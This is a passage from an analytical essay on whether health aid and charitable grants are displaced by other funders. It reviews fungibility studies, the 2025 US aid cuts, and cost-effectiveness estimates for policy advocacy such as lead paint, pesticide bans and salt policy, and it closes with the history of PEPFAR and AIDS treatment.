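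David Roodman made a more durable objection, summarised in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that governments receiving more health aid may spend less of their own money on health, but doubted that anyone had shown why. Aid might cause governments to spend less, donors might send more aid to governments that spend little, or a third factor might affect both.

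Lu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with instruments, variables that should affect health spending only through aid. They mostly used past values of the same budget figures. A standard test of whether instruments are valid becomes unreliable when there are too many of them. When Roodman reduced the number, the instruments began to fail the test.

Roodman also thought that full displacement defied common sense, because it would mean that America's AIDS programme had put nobody on treatment. Lu and her colleague Christopher Murray replied that newer data and many other models gave the same result. This is good evidence for the correlation, but Roodman was questioning its cause.

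Batniji and Bendavid (2013) point out in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* that the average hides large differences between countries. As aid rose, domestic health spending fell in some countries and stayed the same or rose in others. They suggest that governments may be less likely to cut their spending when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something they already fund. They also cite a study of aid to all sectors in which displaced aid did as much for growth and infant survival as aid spent where donors intended.

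### Later estimates

Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, used data on 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. They found that a 1% rise in health aid through governments was associated with a 0.026% fall in governments' own health spending as a share of national income. For a country with average levels of both, that is a fall of about 16 cents per dollar of aid at first, and about 50 cents once later budgets have adjusted. Both figures are at most half of what Lu and colleagues found.

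Even this smaller effect disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person instead of as a share of national income, and it depended on how many past years they used as instruments. Aid that bypassed governments had no detectable effect on government spending, so the large increases that Lu and colleagues reported did not reappear. Households paid slightly less for their own health care when aid of either kind rose. This is also displacement, but few donors would object to reducing poor families' medical bills.

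These studies are less informative for a donor to GiveWell's charities than they seem. Most of that donor's money goes through charities, and neither Lu's team nor Federspiel and Borghi found that governments cut their own spending in response to aid given that way. But a GiveWell grant could entirely displace a Global Fund grant without changing any government's own spending, because the Global Fund's money is also aid. Losses of staff may not show up in budgets either, such as the health workers the charity hired away in Deserranno's Ugandan experiment.

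Whether governments put the money back when aid falls matters to both donors and critics. Lu and colleagues assumed that they do, at the same rate as they cut spending when aid rises. Dieleman and Hanlon (2014), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, estimated the two effects separately, using 16 years of data from 119 countries. They estimated that displacement reduced total government health spending by about $153 billion between 1995 and 2010. They found no clear sign that governments replaced aid when it fell, but the margin of error is wide enough that governments could have replaced most of the lost money or none of it.

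If governments cut their health spending when aid arrives and don't restore it when aid leaves, a short-lived programme could leave a country with less health spending than before. That would be a strong form of claim 3, and it would give donors a reason to promise support for many years or to avoid funding what governments already fund.

### Rulers, taxpayers and donors

Aid could add to health budgets and still damage the governments that run them. In *The Great Escape* (2013), Angus Deaton argues that a state normally has to tax its people to pay for soldiers, police and officials. People who pay taxes and get nothing back will resist or try to remove the government, so rulers have a reason to provide services. A ruler who gets much of the budget from abroad needs less from taxpayers and can ignore them. Donors often keep paying because stopping would hurt the people they want to help.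 Deaton prefers help that bypasses such states, like research into diseases of the poor and fairer trade policies in rich countries.

If he is right, countries that receive more aid should collect less tax. An IMF team led by Sanjeev Gupta found in 2003 that governments offset about 28% of grants by collecting less revenue. In 2014, Oliver Morrissey, Wilson Prichard and Samantha Torrance repeated the analysis with better tax data and found no robust evidence that tax collection fell as aid rose.

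Other economists have studied aid's effect on political institutions directly. In *The Curse of Aid* (2008), Simeon Djankov, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol examined 108 countries between 1960 and 1999. They estimated that a country that received more aid over five years than three-quarters of the sample would lose between half a point and a full point on a ten-point scale of democracy. They found a much smaller effect for oil revenue, which rulers can also get without taxing anyone.

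Sam Jones and Finn Tarp came to the opposite conclusion in *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (2016). They found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions overall, mostly because of steady funding for things like courts, elections and public administration. Aid for other purposes contributed much less. Their results count against the view that aid generally weakens institutions, but they don't show that paying for health care improves them.

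Donors choose where to send money, which can bias all of these estimates in either direction. Aid may look harmful because a country received emergency aid when its government was collapsing, or helpful because donors rewarded a country that had just held its first free election. The period also matters, because most of the years that Djankov and his co-authors studied fell within the Cold War, when donors often supported dictators for siding with them.

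In 2017, Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov made a cleaner comparison using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which rotates among its members. Former colonies of the country that holds the presidency while the budget is being prepared tend to get more aid, and the rotation is unrelated to politics in those former colonies. They found that the extra aid improved human rights and democracy, though the gains soon faded. Faisal Ahmed, however, reported in 2016 that American aid harmed political rights, using shifts in the make-up of the US House of Representatives to isolate changes in aid. Both results could be correct if European donors attached more conditions about democracy and American donors cared more about having allies.

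Deaton's argument is most plausible where aid funds much of what a state does. GiveWell's largest grant, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, averages $92 million a year, while the US Agency for International Development (USAID) alone spent about $1.2 billion there in 2024. A government also can't use bed nets to pay its soldiers. The risk will grow if philanthropy funds most of a country's malaria programme for decades, because the government may never learn to pay for nets itself.

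### Whether charities take money from each other

A successful appeal for nets could also reduce what people give to other charities. In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm looked for this effect in Britain, where large aid charities run joint appeals after major disasters. They tracked what donors gave to the appeals and to other charities. The appeals raised total giving and changed when people gave to other charities, but did not reduce the overall amount those charities received.

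This is encouraging for anyone raising money for global health, but disaster appeals are brief and dramatic. A lifelong pledge of a tenth of one's income to bed nets is more likely to replace donations to another charity than a $100 gift after an earthquake, which the donor may cover by spending less on clothes.

Government grants can also reduce private giving when the charities that receive them do less fundraising. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated that a grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value, and that reduced fundraising explained almost all of the drop. Few donors seem to have noticed the grant and given less in response.

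On those figures, a $1 million grant would raise a charity's income by only $250,000, though the charity would also save money on fundraising. A large philanthropic grant could have the same effect, and a funder who checked only whether other funders had withdrawn would miss it. The funder can fix this fairly easily by asking the charity to keep up its fundraising.

The effect also varies. In 2014 Andreoni, Payne and Smith compared British charities that won lottery-funded grants with charities whose applications were rejected. The grants did not reduce the winners' other income on average. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than charities that never applied because, like the winners, they wanted to expand.

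### What the United States cut in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, cancelled many programmes and then dissolved USAID. These cuts offered an unusually good test of claim 5. The United States did not cut aid because Nigeria or Malawi had started spending more on health, so reverse causation is much less of a concern than usual.

In April 2026 the Center for Global Development published USAID's figures for the financial year that ended in September 2025. The cuts began roughly a quarter of the way through that year.

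| Purpose | Change in spending, 2024 to 2025 | Change in new commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian relief | −27% | −62% |
| HIV/AIDS | −34% | −45% |
| Malaria | −18% | +44% |
| Maternal and child health | −25% | −11% |
| Nutrition | −35% | −9% |
| All USAID programmes | −23% | −43% |

The cuts were therefore uneven, and much smaller for malaria than early announcements suggested. The figures exclude some aid from other American agencies, including part of the HIV programme and some food aid.

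### Who filled the gaps

Nigeria's parliament quickly added $200 million to the health budget. The Center for Global Development (2025) called this exceptional for a country at Nigeria's income level, but the increase covered only about two-fifths of the roughly $500 million in American health aid that Nigeria may have lost. South Africa promised more money for HIV treatment. Across countries, governments' financial response was "both delayed and limited".

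Other rich countries mostly could not or would not help, because many were cutting aid themselves. The OECD expected total aid to fall by 9% to 17% in 2025.

Private donors rescued some of the programmes USAID had cancelled. A team called Project Resource Optimization spent months talking to the organisations that ran them and identifying those that most needed money. In *The many tragedies of ending US aid*, Harford (2025) reports that the team first called its work the Lifeboat Project, and warns that lifeboats work only if there are enough of them and help is on the way. The Center for Global Development listed just 12 large cancelled awards to which the US had already committed $2.5 billion, nearly six times what GiveWell directed to all programmes in 2025.

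When the US cut aid, the largest source of replacement money was often the US government itself. It reversed some cancellations, partly under pressure from Congress, and new commitments for malaria ended the year higher than before. The Center for Global Development reported that the administration asked for $2.5 billion in humanitarian and food aid for 2026, and Congress approved $6.6 billion. That was still well below the $10.3 billion of 2024.

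### How many people died

The Center for Global Development estimated deaths from the cuts with a simple calculation:

lives lost = dollars cut ÷ cost of saving a life

Its December 2025 update estimated that saving a life cost an average of $3,457 through American health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian and food aid. Health spending had fallen by $3.1 billion compared with 2024, and humanitarian spending by $1.9 billion, which implied about 1 million deaths. Comparing with 2023 instead gave about 510,000 deaths, and using new commitments rather than spending gave between 670,000 and 1.6 million.

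The method assumes that each dollar cut would have saved as many lives as the average dollar. But donors try to fund the most useful work first, and administrators try to protect it from cuts. If the health money that was cut would have saved a life for every $10,000, the $3.1 billion would imply 310,000 deaths instead of 900,000. The headline estimates also did not account for other governments and donors replacing some of the lost money.

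HIV treatment shows that aid spending can fall sharply without a matching rise in deaths. In early 2025, as many as 3.7 million people may have lost access to HIV drugs provided by American-supported programmes. By September, coverage was broadly back to its 2024 level, although American global health spending in the second half of the financial year was about a third lower than a year earlier. The programme had protected drugs and cut testing, staff and the enrolment of new patients. Some providers were probably also using up money and supplies they already had. The Center concluded in April that deaths in 2025 were likely to be much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian crises.

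Much of the harm may come later, because people who never took a test won't start treatment and clinics that have used up their reserves can't draw on them again. Longer-term projections of deaths are far higher. One study, described in the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths*, covers the period to 2030. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) covers cuts by donors generally and projects between 9.4 million and 22.6 million additional deaths by 2030, depending on how deep the cuts are. Both studies extrapolate from past relationships between aid and death rates across countries, so they face the same difficulty in establishing causation that Roodman raised about budgets.

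Direct evidence of deaths from the cuts is scarcer. Associated Press reporters documented deaths linked to the cuts in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). These cases refute the American government's repeated insistence that nobody died because of the cuts, but they can't establish a total. Many of the people who collected mortality data also lost their jobs because of the cuts.

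### Why a sudden cut is a different test

The events of 2025 show that when a very large funder leaves without warning, others replace only part of the money. A donor considering claim 5 usually wants to know what would have happened if the aid had never come, and the answer could be quite different.

Suppose a foreign donor pays $100 million a year for a country's clinics. Without that support, the government might have built up a smaller system over ten years and now be spending $40 million a year on it. If the donor leaves overnight, the government may find only $10 million in the first year, because it has already set its budget and has no staff to take over. A researcher looking at that year would conclude that the government would have covered 10% of the cost without aid, when the correct figure is 40%.

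A sudden cut can also make aid look less important than it was. The clinics, trained nurses and stocks of medicine that aid paid for lose their value only gradually after the money stops, so deaths in the first year understate the aid's effect.

How much lost aid others replace also depends on the programme. Analysing the proposed 2026 budget, the Center for Global Development judged that countries would probably replace some lost vaccine aid themselves. But in the past, where the American HIV drug programme was absent, hardly anyone else provided treatment on a similar scale.

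Whether other funders replace missing aid also depends on the size of the gap. When the Against Malaria Foundation passed up five net distributions, other funders filled three of the gaps within nine months because each was small. Replacing every American programme at once was beyond them, especially while their own budgets were shrinking. The poor response in 2025 therefore doesn't show that other funders would fail to replace a single $10 million grant in a normal year. It does suggest that fewer funders than usual have spare money now, which makes displacement less likely for grants made while aid budgets stay low.

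The United States is increasingly giving its remaining health aid through agreements with governments rather than through charities. If Lu and colleagues are right about what causes displacement, finance ministries will cut their own health spending more in response to this aid than they did when it went to charities. Agreements that require governments to maintain their health budgets could prevent this, but only if someone checks what the governments spend.

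## Estimates and evaluations of policy advocacy

Claim 4 says that systemic work does more good per dollar than the best direct aid. To test it, someone has to estimate what a campaign achieves for its money, and most evaluators who try use some version of this formula:

good per dollar = (change in the chance of reform × yearly benefit × years by which reform comes sooner × compliance) ÷ cost

The formula counts years because many good laws would eventually pass anyway. If a campaign wins a ban in 2026 that would otherwise have come in 2036, it deserves credit for only ten years of the ban. Compliance is the share of the full benefit that remains when some people ignore the law.

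Suppose a $1 million campaign for a road-safety law raises the law's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. The law would prevent 500 deaths a year if everyone obeyed it, but compliance is 50%, and without the campaign it would have passed ten years later. On average, the campaign prevents 0.2 × 500 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 deaths, at a cost of $2,000 per death. Bed nets in Ituri cost more, at about $3,800 per death prevented. The table shows how the campaign's cost per death changes if either the increase in the law's chance of passing or the number of years gained is ten times smaller.

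| | Law comes 10 years sooner | Law comes 1 year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rises by 20 points | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance rises by 2 points | $20,000 | $200,000 |

A campaigner and a sceptic could easily differ by a factor of ten on either number, and the outcome won't show who was right, because the law passes or fails only once. If it passes, nobody can observe how likely it was to pass without the campaign, or when it would otherwise have passed.

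### Lead paint

Lead damages children's brains and lowers their earnings as adults. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) tests paint on sale in poorer countries, shows governments the results and helps manufacturers change their ingredients. It started in Malawi, which had a limit on lead in paint but had never enforced it because officials didn't know that local paint contained lead. After seeing LEEP's results, the country's Bureau of Standards agreed to start monitoring.

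LEEP (2021) estimated that this work would avert the loss of one year of healthy life, or one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), for $14. It converted income gains into DALYs.

| Input | LEEP's figure for Malawi |
|---|---|
| Chance that enforcement happens | 80% |
| Years by which it comes sooner | 8 |
| Compliance | 25% in the first year, 50% in the second, 100% by the fifteenth |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% |
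| Cost to LEEP | $80,000 a year for 5 years |
| Cost to the government | $75,000 a year for 8 years, counted at half |

LEEP calls the eight years "a guess". With four years, the cost per DALY rises to $21 but doesn't double, because the model includes government enforcement costs only for the years that LEEP brings forward. The estimate is more sensitive to the share of lead exposure that comes from paint. LEEP found no figure for poorer countries, so it took an American estimate of 70% and cut it to 20%. If the true share is 5%, the cost is $48 per DALY.

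In 2024 LEEP published a new estimate for 13 countries, averaging $4.49 per DALY or equivalent and ranging from $0.78 to $12.93. Most of the estimate is a forecast. The model runs to 2100, and 84% of the benefit is extra income.

LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that brands selling lead paint for homes fell from 88% of Pakistan's market for oil-based paint in 2021 to 41% in 2024. In Malawi, brands using lead ingredients fell from 89% of the market to 4%. But two large manufacturers there still have contaminated paint, so 48% of the market remains slightly over the legal limit. The 2021 model implied that about 60% of the market would comply by now, and 52% does. Malawi is probably ahead of the forecast on the amount of lead in paint, though, because the contaminated brands exceed the limit by 10 to 100 parts per million, compared with thousands in 2021.

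These are measurements of paint, and LEEP uses a model to infer the benefit to children. The evidence that LEEP caused the change is strongest in Malawi, where officials said its study prompted them to act. In Pakistan, 20 brands changed their ingredients while LEEP was working there, but no comparison shows how many would have done so without LEEP.

An additional donation may also buy less than the average past donation. LEEP raised $13.3 million in 2025, spent $4.9 million and ended the year with about $17 million, most of it reserved for planned work. It expects spending to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled, so the money may not go unspent for long. But it is expanding into countries like Indonesia and Vietnam, where it has found governments slower and more bureaucratic.

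### Pesticide bans

Pesticides account for between 110,000 and 168,000 suicides a year. The Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention helps governments identify the most lethal products and ban them. GiveWell made its first grant to the centre, $1.3 million, in 2017. GiveWell's *Considering policy advocacy organizations* (2018) describes the grant as a departure from the kinds of programme it had funded before.

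GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* explains a further grant of about $7 million in 2021. GiveWell put the chance of affecting policy at 60% in Nepal and Sri Lanka, 50% in the Indian state of Maharashtra and 30% in China. It reduced its default of ten years for any policy change to nine because other countries were already moving towards bans. It estimated that the grant would be about 50 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. More than half of the lives it expected the grant to save were in China, where the centre had not yet started work.

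The evidence that pesticide bans prevent deaths is observational. Sri Lanka's suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005, after the government banned several common pesticides, but no similar fall followed other bans there. *Longer-term impact of pesticide bans on suicide in South Korea* reports that pesticide suicides fell by 15% in the year after bans began and by a further 36% the next year. Bruna Rubbo, a researcher at the University of Bristol, found nine newer studies from Asia, all of which reported fewer pesticide suicides after bans. The effect on total suicides is less consistent. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell to less than half the expected number after a 2011 ban, while total suicides stayed on their earlier trend.

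Nepal is the best test of the centre's own work. GiveWell credits the centre with contributing to bans there in 2019 and thought they might prevent hundreds of deaths a year. Police figures in The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal bans three more pesticides to tackle growing suicide cases* (2024) show that deaths by poison fell by 388, from 1,320 in 2018–19 to 932 in 2022–23. But total suicides reached a record 7,223 in 2023–24, and Our World in Data describes the national rate as unchanged. National totals can't show whether the bans saved hundreds of people a year while other causes pushed the total up, or whether some people turned to other methods. Open Philanthropy found the case good enough to give the centre another $12.5 million in June 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention*.

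### Alcohol and salt

Alcohol is a harder target because the industry opposes regulation and each policy has a smaller effect. In December 2021 GiveWell recommended $15 million for RESET Alcohol, a group of six organisations that mainly seeks higher alcohol taxes in four countries. GiveWell modelled a tax rise worth 10% of the price. It guessed that the grant would increase the chance of such a rise by 35%, and counted ten years of benefit. It assumed that the rise would cut alcohol deaths by about 5%. This was cautious, since David Roodman's review of tax changes in richer countries had suggested a fall of 9% to 25% in deaths from diseases caused by alcohol. GiveWell roughly estimated that the grant might exceed its minimum for funding, which was then 8 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

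The boldest estimate for salt policy comes from CEARCH, a small research and grantmaking organisation. In a report updated in August 2025, its director, Joel Tan, calculates that advocacy for salt taxes, limits on salt in processed food and similar measures averts 23,168 DALYs per $100,000, or about $4.30 per DALY, making it around 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. He gives a campaign only a 9% chance of success, but he estimates that a country has a 1% chance each year of adopting such policies on its own, which implies an average wait of a century. He therefore credits a successful campaign with far more years of impact than the eight to ten that LEEP and GiveWell allow.

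CEARCH first estimated about 191,000 DALYs per $100,000. A later version, since replaced by Tan's full report, lowered the estimate to about 49,000. Further work reduced it to 37,000 and then to 23,168, about an eighth of the original figure.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates have persuaded well over a thousand food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. Comparing the campaigns with bed nets or cash transfers requires a judgement about how much it is worth to improve a chicken's life. If improving one year of a chicken's life is worth a thousandth of a healthy human year, the campaigns do roughly 7 to 90 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, but if it is worth a hundred-thousandth, they do less.

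Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports on a 2025 count by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of advocacy groups. Of the 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, 92% had fulfilled their commitments. This is the share of companies, not hens, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a large supermarket chain.

It also leaves out the pledges due in 2025, which have gone worse. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, Mukha (2026) finds that most companies with 2025 pledges in China have not met them. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), an advocates' press release on LiveNews.co.nz, names ten multinationals that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed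 doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels comply with its pledge, and none in Greater China. Unilever, which the alliance had praised in 2025, now says it will end its commitment to reach 100% globally.

The cage-free share of American laying hens rose from 5% in 2015 to 45.7% in 2025, or roughly 120 million more hens outside cages in a flock of about 300 million. How much of this increase the corporate campaigns caused is a matter of judgement. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, and advocates campaigned for many of those laws too. In the online discussion *Cage-free in the US*, one reader asked whether effective altruists deserved 1%, 10% or 20% of the credit. Another, after five minutes' thought, suggested that their funding was over 85% responsible worldwide.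 Applied to the American increase, shares from 1% to 85% would credit effective altruists with about 1 million to 100 million hens.

### On GiveWell's scale

LEEP calculates from GiveWell's figures that cash transfers avert one DALY or equivalent for $746. Dividing $746 by another programme's cost per DALY shows roughly how many times as cost-effective as cash transfers that programme is.

| Programme | Estimate by | Times cash |
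|---|---|---|
| Bed nets in Ituri | GiveWell | 16 |
| Cutting salt in China and India | GiveWell | 14 |
| Pesticide bans | GiveWell | about 50 |
| Lead paint, Malawi | LEEP | about 53 |
| Lead paint, 13 countries | LEEP | about 166 |
| Salt policy | CEARCH | about 170 |

On these numbers alone, donors should move money from nets to advocacy until the best campaigns have all they can use, but the estimates for nets and advocacy aren't treated the same way.

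Tan has said that CEARCH's estimates may be up to three times too high compared with GiveWell's, because GiveWell is stricter about each input and makes more deductions. A threefold correction would lower the estimate for salt policy from 30 times as good as GiveWell's charities to about 10. GiveWell's own preliminary estimate for cutting salt, from July 2025, is lower still. It put the cost at $855 per death averted, but rated the work only 14 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, slightly below the nets in Ituri. These two figures are consistent if GiveWell gives each of these deaths much less weight than a young child's, which is plausible because high blood pressure mostly kills older people. GiveWell was assessing a different programme in different countries, so strictness does not explain the whole gap. Still, a donor who read only the "30x" figure would expect far more from this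 kind of work than GiveWell does.

Selection also inflates estimates for advocacy. LEEP could put the chance of success in Malawi at 80% because officials had already agreed to act. Suppose ten charities each spend $400,000 on similar campaigns and one succeeds. If only the successful charity publishes a calculation, its campaign will look ten times as cost-effective as the ten campaigns together. A donor who picks the highest of many rough estimates faces a similar bias, because the highest is likely to contain a large upward error. GiveWell says its estimates usually fall as it learns more, and CEARCH's did.

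Several groups can also claim credit for the same law. The University of Edinburgh, which houses the pesticide centre, told REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, that its research had led to bans in India in 2018 and Nepal in 2019. GiveWell credits the centre with contributing to Nepal's bans but found that its work had not yet led to further regulation in India. Both accounts could be accurate, because the research began long before the centre opened. A funder who credited the centre with everything the university claims would overestimate what the grant achieved. Shapley values could divide the credit among the groups, but a donor mainly needs to know what would happen without the next grant.

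Some campaigns could still look cost-effective after large downward corrections to their estimates. LEEP's cost-effectiveness estimate for 13 countries could fall tenfold and still match that of the nets in Ituri. This supports claim 4 for a few cheap campaigns on neglected problems where the government had no strong objection. It is much weaker evidence for campaigns on trade rules or debt, where opponents are powerful and donors can't check the results by testing products bought in shops.

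### Criminal justice

Open Philanthropy's work on American criminal justice was much closer to what the critics have in mind. From 2015 it funded groups that wanted to reduce incarceration, including organisers in the communities most affected. In November 2021 it turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in initial funding. That brought its total spending on the cause to about $200 million.

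The programme had become less attractive to Open Philanthropy mainly because other uses of the money looked better. Open Philanthropy originally wanted its American grants to do about 100 times as much good as giving the money to an average American, which is roughly as much good as giving cash to someone in extreme poverty. By 2019 it thought GiveWell's charities did closer to 1,000 times as much good, and many of its American grants could not match that. Independence also gave the team a better chance of attracting donors who cared about criminal justice for its own sake.

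By a rough calculation, $200 million spent through GiveWell at $5,000 per death averted would save 40,000 children. If each child who dies loses 50 healthy years, that is 2 million years. If a year in prison is half as bad as losing a year of life, the programme would have had to prevent 4 million years of imprisonment to do equal good, for example by keeping 400,000 people out for ten years. That is about a fifth of everyone in American prisons and jails when the programme began.

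The number of prisoners fell during those years, but it had been falling since about 2009, and the largest drop came in 2020 because of the pandemic. Nobody can say with confidence how much the grants contributed. Sempere reviewed the programme in 2022 and judged that it was probably a mistake from a utilitarian point of view. Someone who thinks a country owes its prisoners justice, whatever it costs to help people elsewhere, could reject the comparison, as Crary would.

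### Betting on many campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, argue that funders shouldn't expect to measure advocacy grant by grant. They compare two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades and won in 2010. Advocates of a limit on carbon emissions ran a similar campaign, backed by big business and helped by a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been luck. Most campaigns fail, and a method that worked once may not work again because opponents learn to counter it. Phone calls to Congress, for example, stopped having much effect once everyone was making them.

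Interim goals can mislead funders too. A victory in one state may alert the opposition, and a modest law may satisfy politicians who would otherwise have passed a better one. Even a major law may not last. Later changes gradually undid the celebrated tax reform that Congress passed in 1986.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to support many different organisations, accept that most grants will fail, and judge the grants as a whole over as long a period as possible. They also recommend evaluating advocates instead of individual campaigns, by asking whether an organisation adapts well and whether policymakers listen to it. This requires "trained judgment" from someone close to the politics. That person will often have friends among the grantees, and Teles and Schmitt warn that advocates have a strong incentive to exaggerate their own importance.

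Open Philanthropy adopted a similar approach and called it hits-based giving. Tan describes salt policy in the same terms and says many donors dislike the risk. CEARCH had moved only about $100,000 a year to this kind of work.

Even a whole collection of campaigns is hard to judge by its results. Suppose a funder backs 20 campaigns, each with a 10% chance of success. There is a 12% chance that all 20 fail, even though the funder chose well. A worse funder, backing 20 campaigns with a 5% chance each, has a 64% chance of at least one success. Telling the two funders apart would take far more than 20 campaigns. Spreading money too thinly would also be a mistake if, as Broi argues, some campaigns achieve nothing until they reach a certain size.

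Funding many campaigns doesn't correct an error shared by all the estimates of their impact. If a funder assumes that each campaign brings reform forward by ten years and the true average is two, the campaigns together do a fifth as much good as estimated.

Funders can check their forecasts without deciding who caused each outcome. If they give a 30% chance to each of 100 outcomes, about 30 should happen. GiveWell recorded 14 forecasts for the alcohol grant. It gave a 40% chance that the grant would contribute to a substantial tax rise in at least one country by July 2025, and a 35% chance that the whole grant would turn out worse than cash. Open Philanthropy then took over the follow-up and renewed the work with $8.2 million in November 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Vital Strategies*. GiveWell's page now lists all 14 forecasts as "unable to assess".

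## Case histories: AIDS treatment and economic growth

Some of the largest changes in poor countries happened in circumstances that nobody can repeat, so the only evidence about them is historical. Two cases come up often in arguments about effective altruism. One is the decision to pay for AIDS drugs in Africa, which many economists advised against. The other is national economic growth, which has reduced poverty far more than any charity has.

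### The advice against AIDS drugs

Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from multiplying in the body. By 2002 they had made AIDS a manageable disease in rich countries, but few Africans could get them. In *HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa* (2002), an article in the Lancet, Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn advised donors to put most of the next increases in HIV funding into prevention. (HAART is a combination of antiretroviral drugs.)

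A press release from UCSF (2002), where Marseille and Kahn worked, explained the calculation. A year's drugs for one person cost $350 and averted about one DALY. Six kinds of prevention, including safer blood supplies and drugs that stop mothers from infecting their babies, averted a DALY for $12.50 on average. So $1 million would avert 80,000 DALYs through prevention and fewer than 3,000 through treatment, a ratio of 28 to 1. If anything, this understates prevention's advantage, because the $350 covered only the cheapest generic drugs, not clinics or staff.

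Most health economists thought much the same. A World Bank review in 2006 ranked antiretroviral treatment 45th out of 60 health programmes for cost-effectiveness, and the economist Emily Oster wrote in Forbes in 2005 that "treating HIV doesn't pay".

The advice also caused anger. In UPI's *AIDS prevention touted over treatment* (2002), the clinical pharmacologist Vincent Idemyor accuses Marseille and his co-authors of implying that more than 25 million infected Africans should die. But they had called it a moral imperative to raise HIV spending to at least $9.2 billion a year, which would have paid for a lot of treatment. Donors had committed only $1.96 billion to the new Global Fund, and the researchers wanted that money to save as many people as possible.

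### What happened instead

Justin Sandefur's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, published in Asterisk, describes how the price of AIDS treatment fell. A year of treatment cost about $100,000 in 1993, $20,000 in 1997 and $150 by 2006, mainly because of generic drugs. From 1995, World Trade Organization rules required countries to enforce drug patents for at least 20 years. Activists, officials and manufacturers in India, Brazil and Thailand worked around those rules and created a market for generics. This was systemic change in the critics' sense, and most of it came before large-scale aid for treatment.

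In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to treat 2 million people. The programme became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Mark Dybul, who helped to design it, recalls that officials first worked out what they could do with the money available, but the White House told them to set a health target and then work out its cost. Participants later said that Bush's staff were persuaded because doctors in Uganda and Haiti had shown that treatment could work in very poor places, and because patients close to death had visibly recovered.

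PEPFAR claims to have saved 25 million lives, and Congress has given it about $100 billion. That is about $4,000 per life, close to GiveWell's estimate for bed nets. Such totals warrant caution. Mead Over, an economist who advised PEPFAR, objected on the Center for Global Development's website that one early study had relied on death rates from a model that already assumed treatment worked. But deaths fell visibly in PEPFAR's main countries within a few years, and the Institute of Medicine also credited it with saving millions of lives in an evaluation of the program.

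### Fixed budgets and fixed prices

Sandefur argues that the economists treated the budget as fixed when it wasn't. The table shows how much this matters at the 2002 prices, assuming that PEPFAR spent all $15 billion on treatment and that any money it took from elsewhere would have paid for prevention at $12.50 per DALY.

| How much of the $15 billion was new | DALYs averted by treatment | DALYs no longer averted by prevention | Net effect |
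|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 million | 1,200 million | −1,157 million |
| $10 billion | 43 million | 400 million | −357 million |
| All of it | 43 million | 0 | +43 million |

Bush described $10 billion of PEPFAR's funding as new money, which is the case in the middle row of the table. So by the economists' figures, PEPFAR would still have been a mistake if the remaining $5 billion would otherwise have gone to cheap prevention.

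But $5 billion could not have bought that much prevention. Oster's figures imply that preventing one HIV infection saves about 22 years of life, so averting 400 million DALYs would mean preventing some 18 million infections. That is nearly three-quarters of the roughly 25 million infections expected worldwide over five years at the rate of the time, and cheap opportunities would have run out long before donors prevented that many. PEPFAR did more good if the alternative would have cost more than about $117 per DALY averted.

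American aid figures suggest that most of the money for HIV was new. *'Show me the money'* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) found that American health aid rose from $1.5 billion in 2000 to $8.3 billion in 2007. About 65% of the 2007 total went to HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. That left $2.9 billion for everything else, nearly twice the entire health aid budget of 2000. Support for health systems, however, fell from roughly $500 million to $330 million, though it showed no clear trend over the longer period from 1995 to 2019.

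New money can still go to the wrong problem. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which affected 3% of its people, and $18 million for malaria, then its leading cause of death. A government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources" and blamed donors.

The price could also change, as officials from UNAIDS, the World Bank and the World Health Organization argued at the time. In a letter replying to Marseille and his co-authors, which appears in MSF's *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic*, they pointed out that the ratio of 28 to 1 had been more than 200 to 1 two years earlier, and predicted that it would keep falling. They added that expanding treatment could itself lower costs by attracting more suppliers.

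They were right about drug prices, but cheaper drugs alone could not close the gap. At $150 a year the ratio is still 12 to 1, and clinics and staff also cost money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention* (Kahn, Marseille and colleagues, 2011), written by a group that included two of the original authors, puts treatment at about $600 per person per year.

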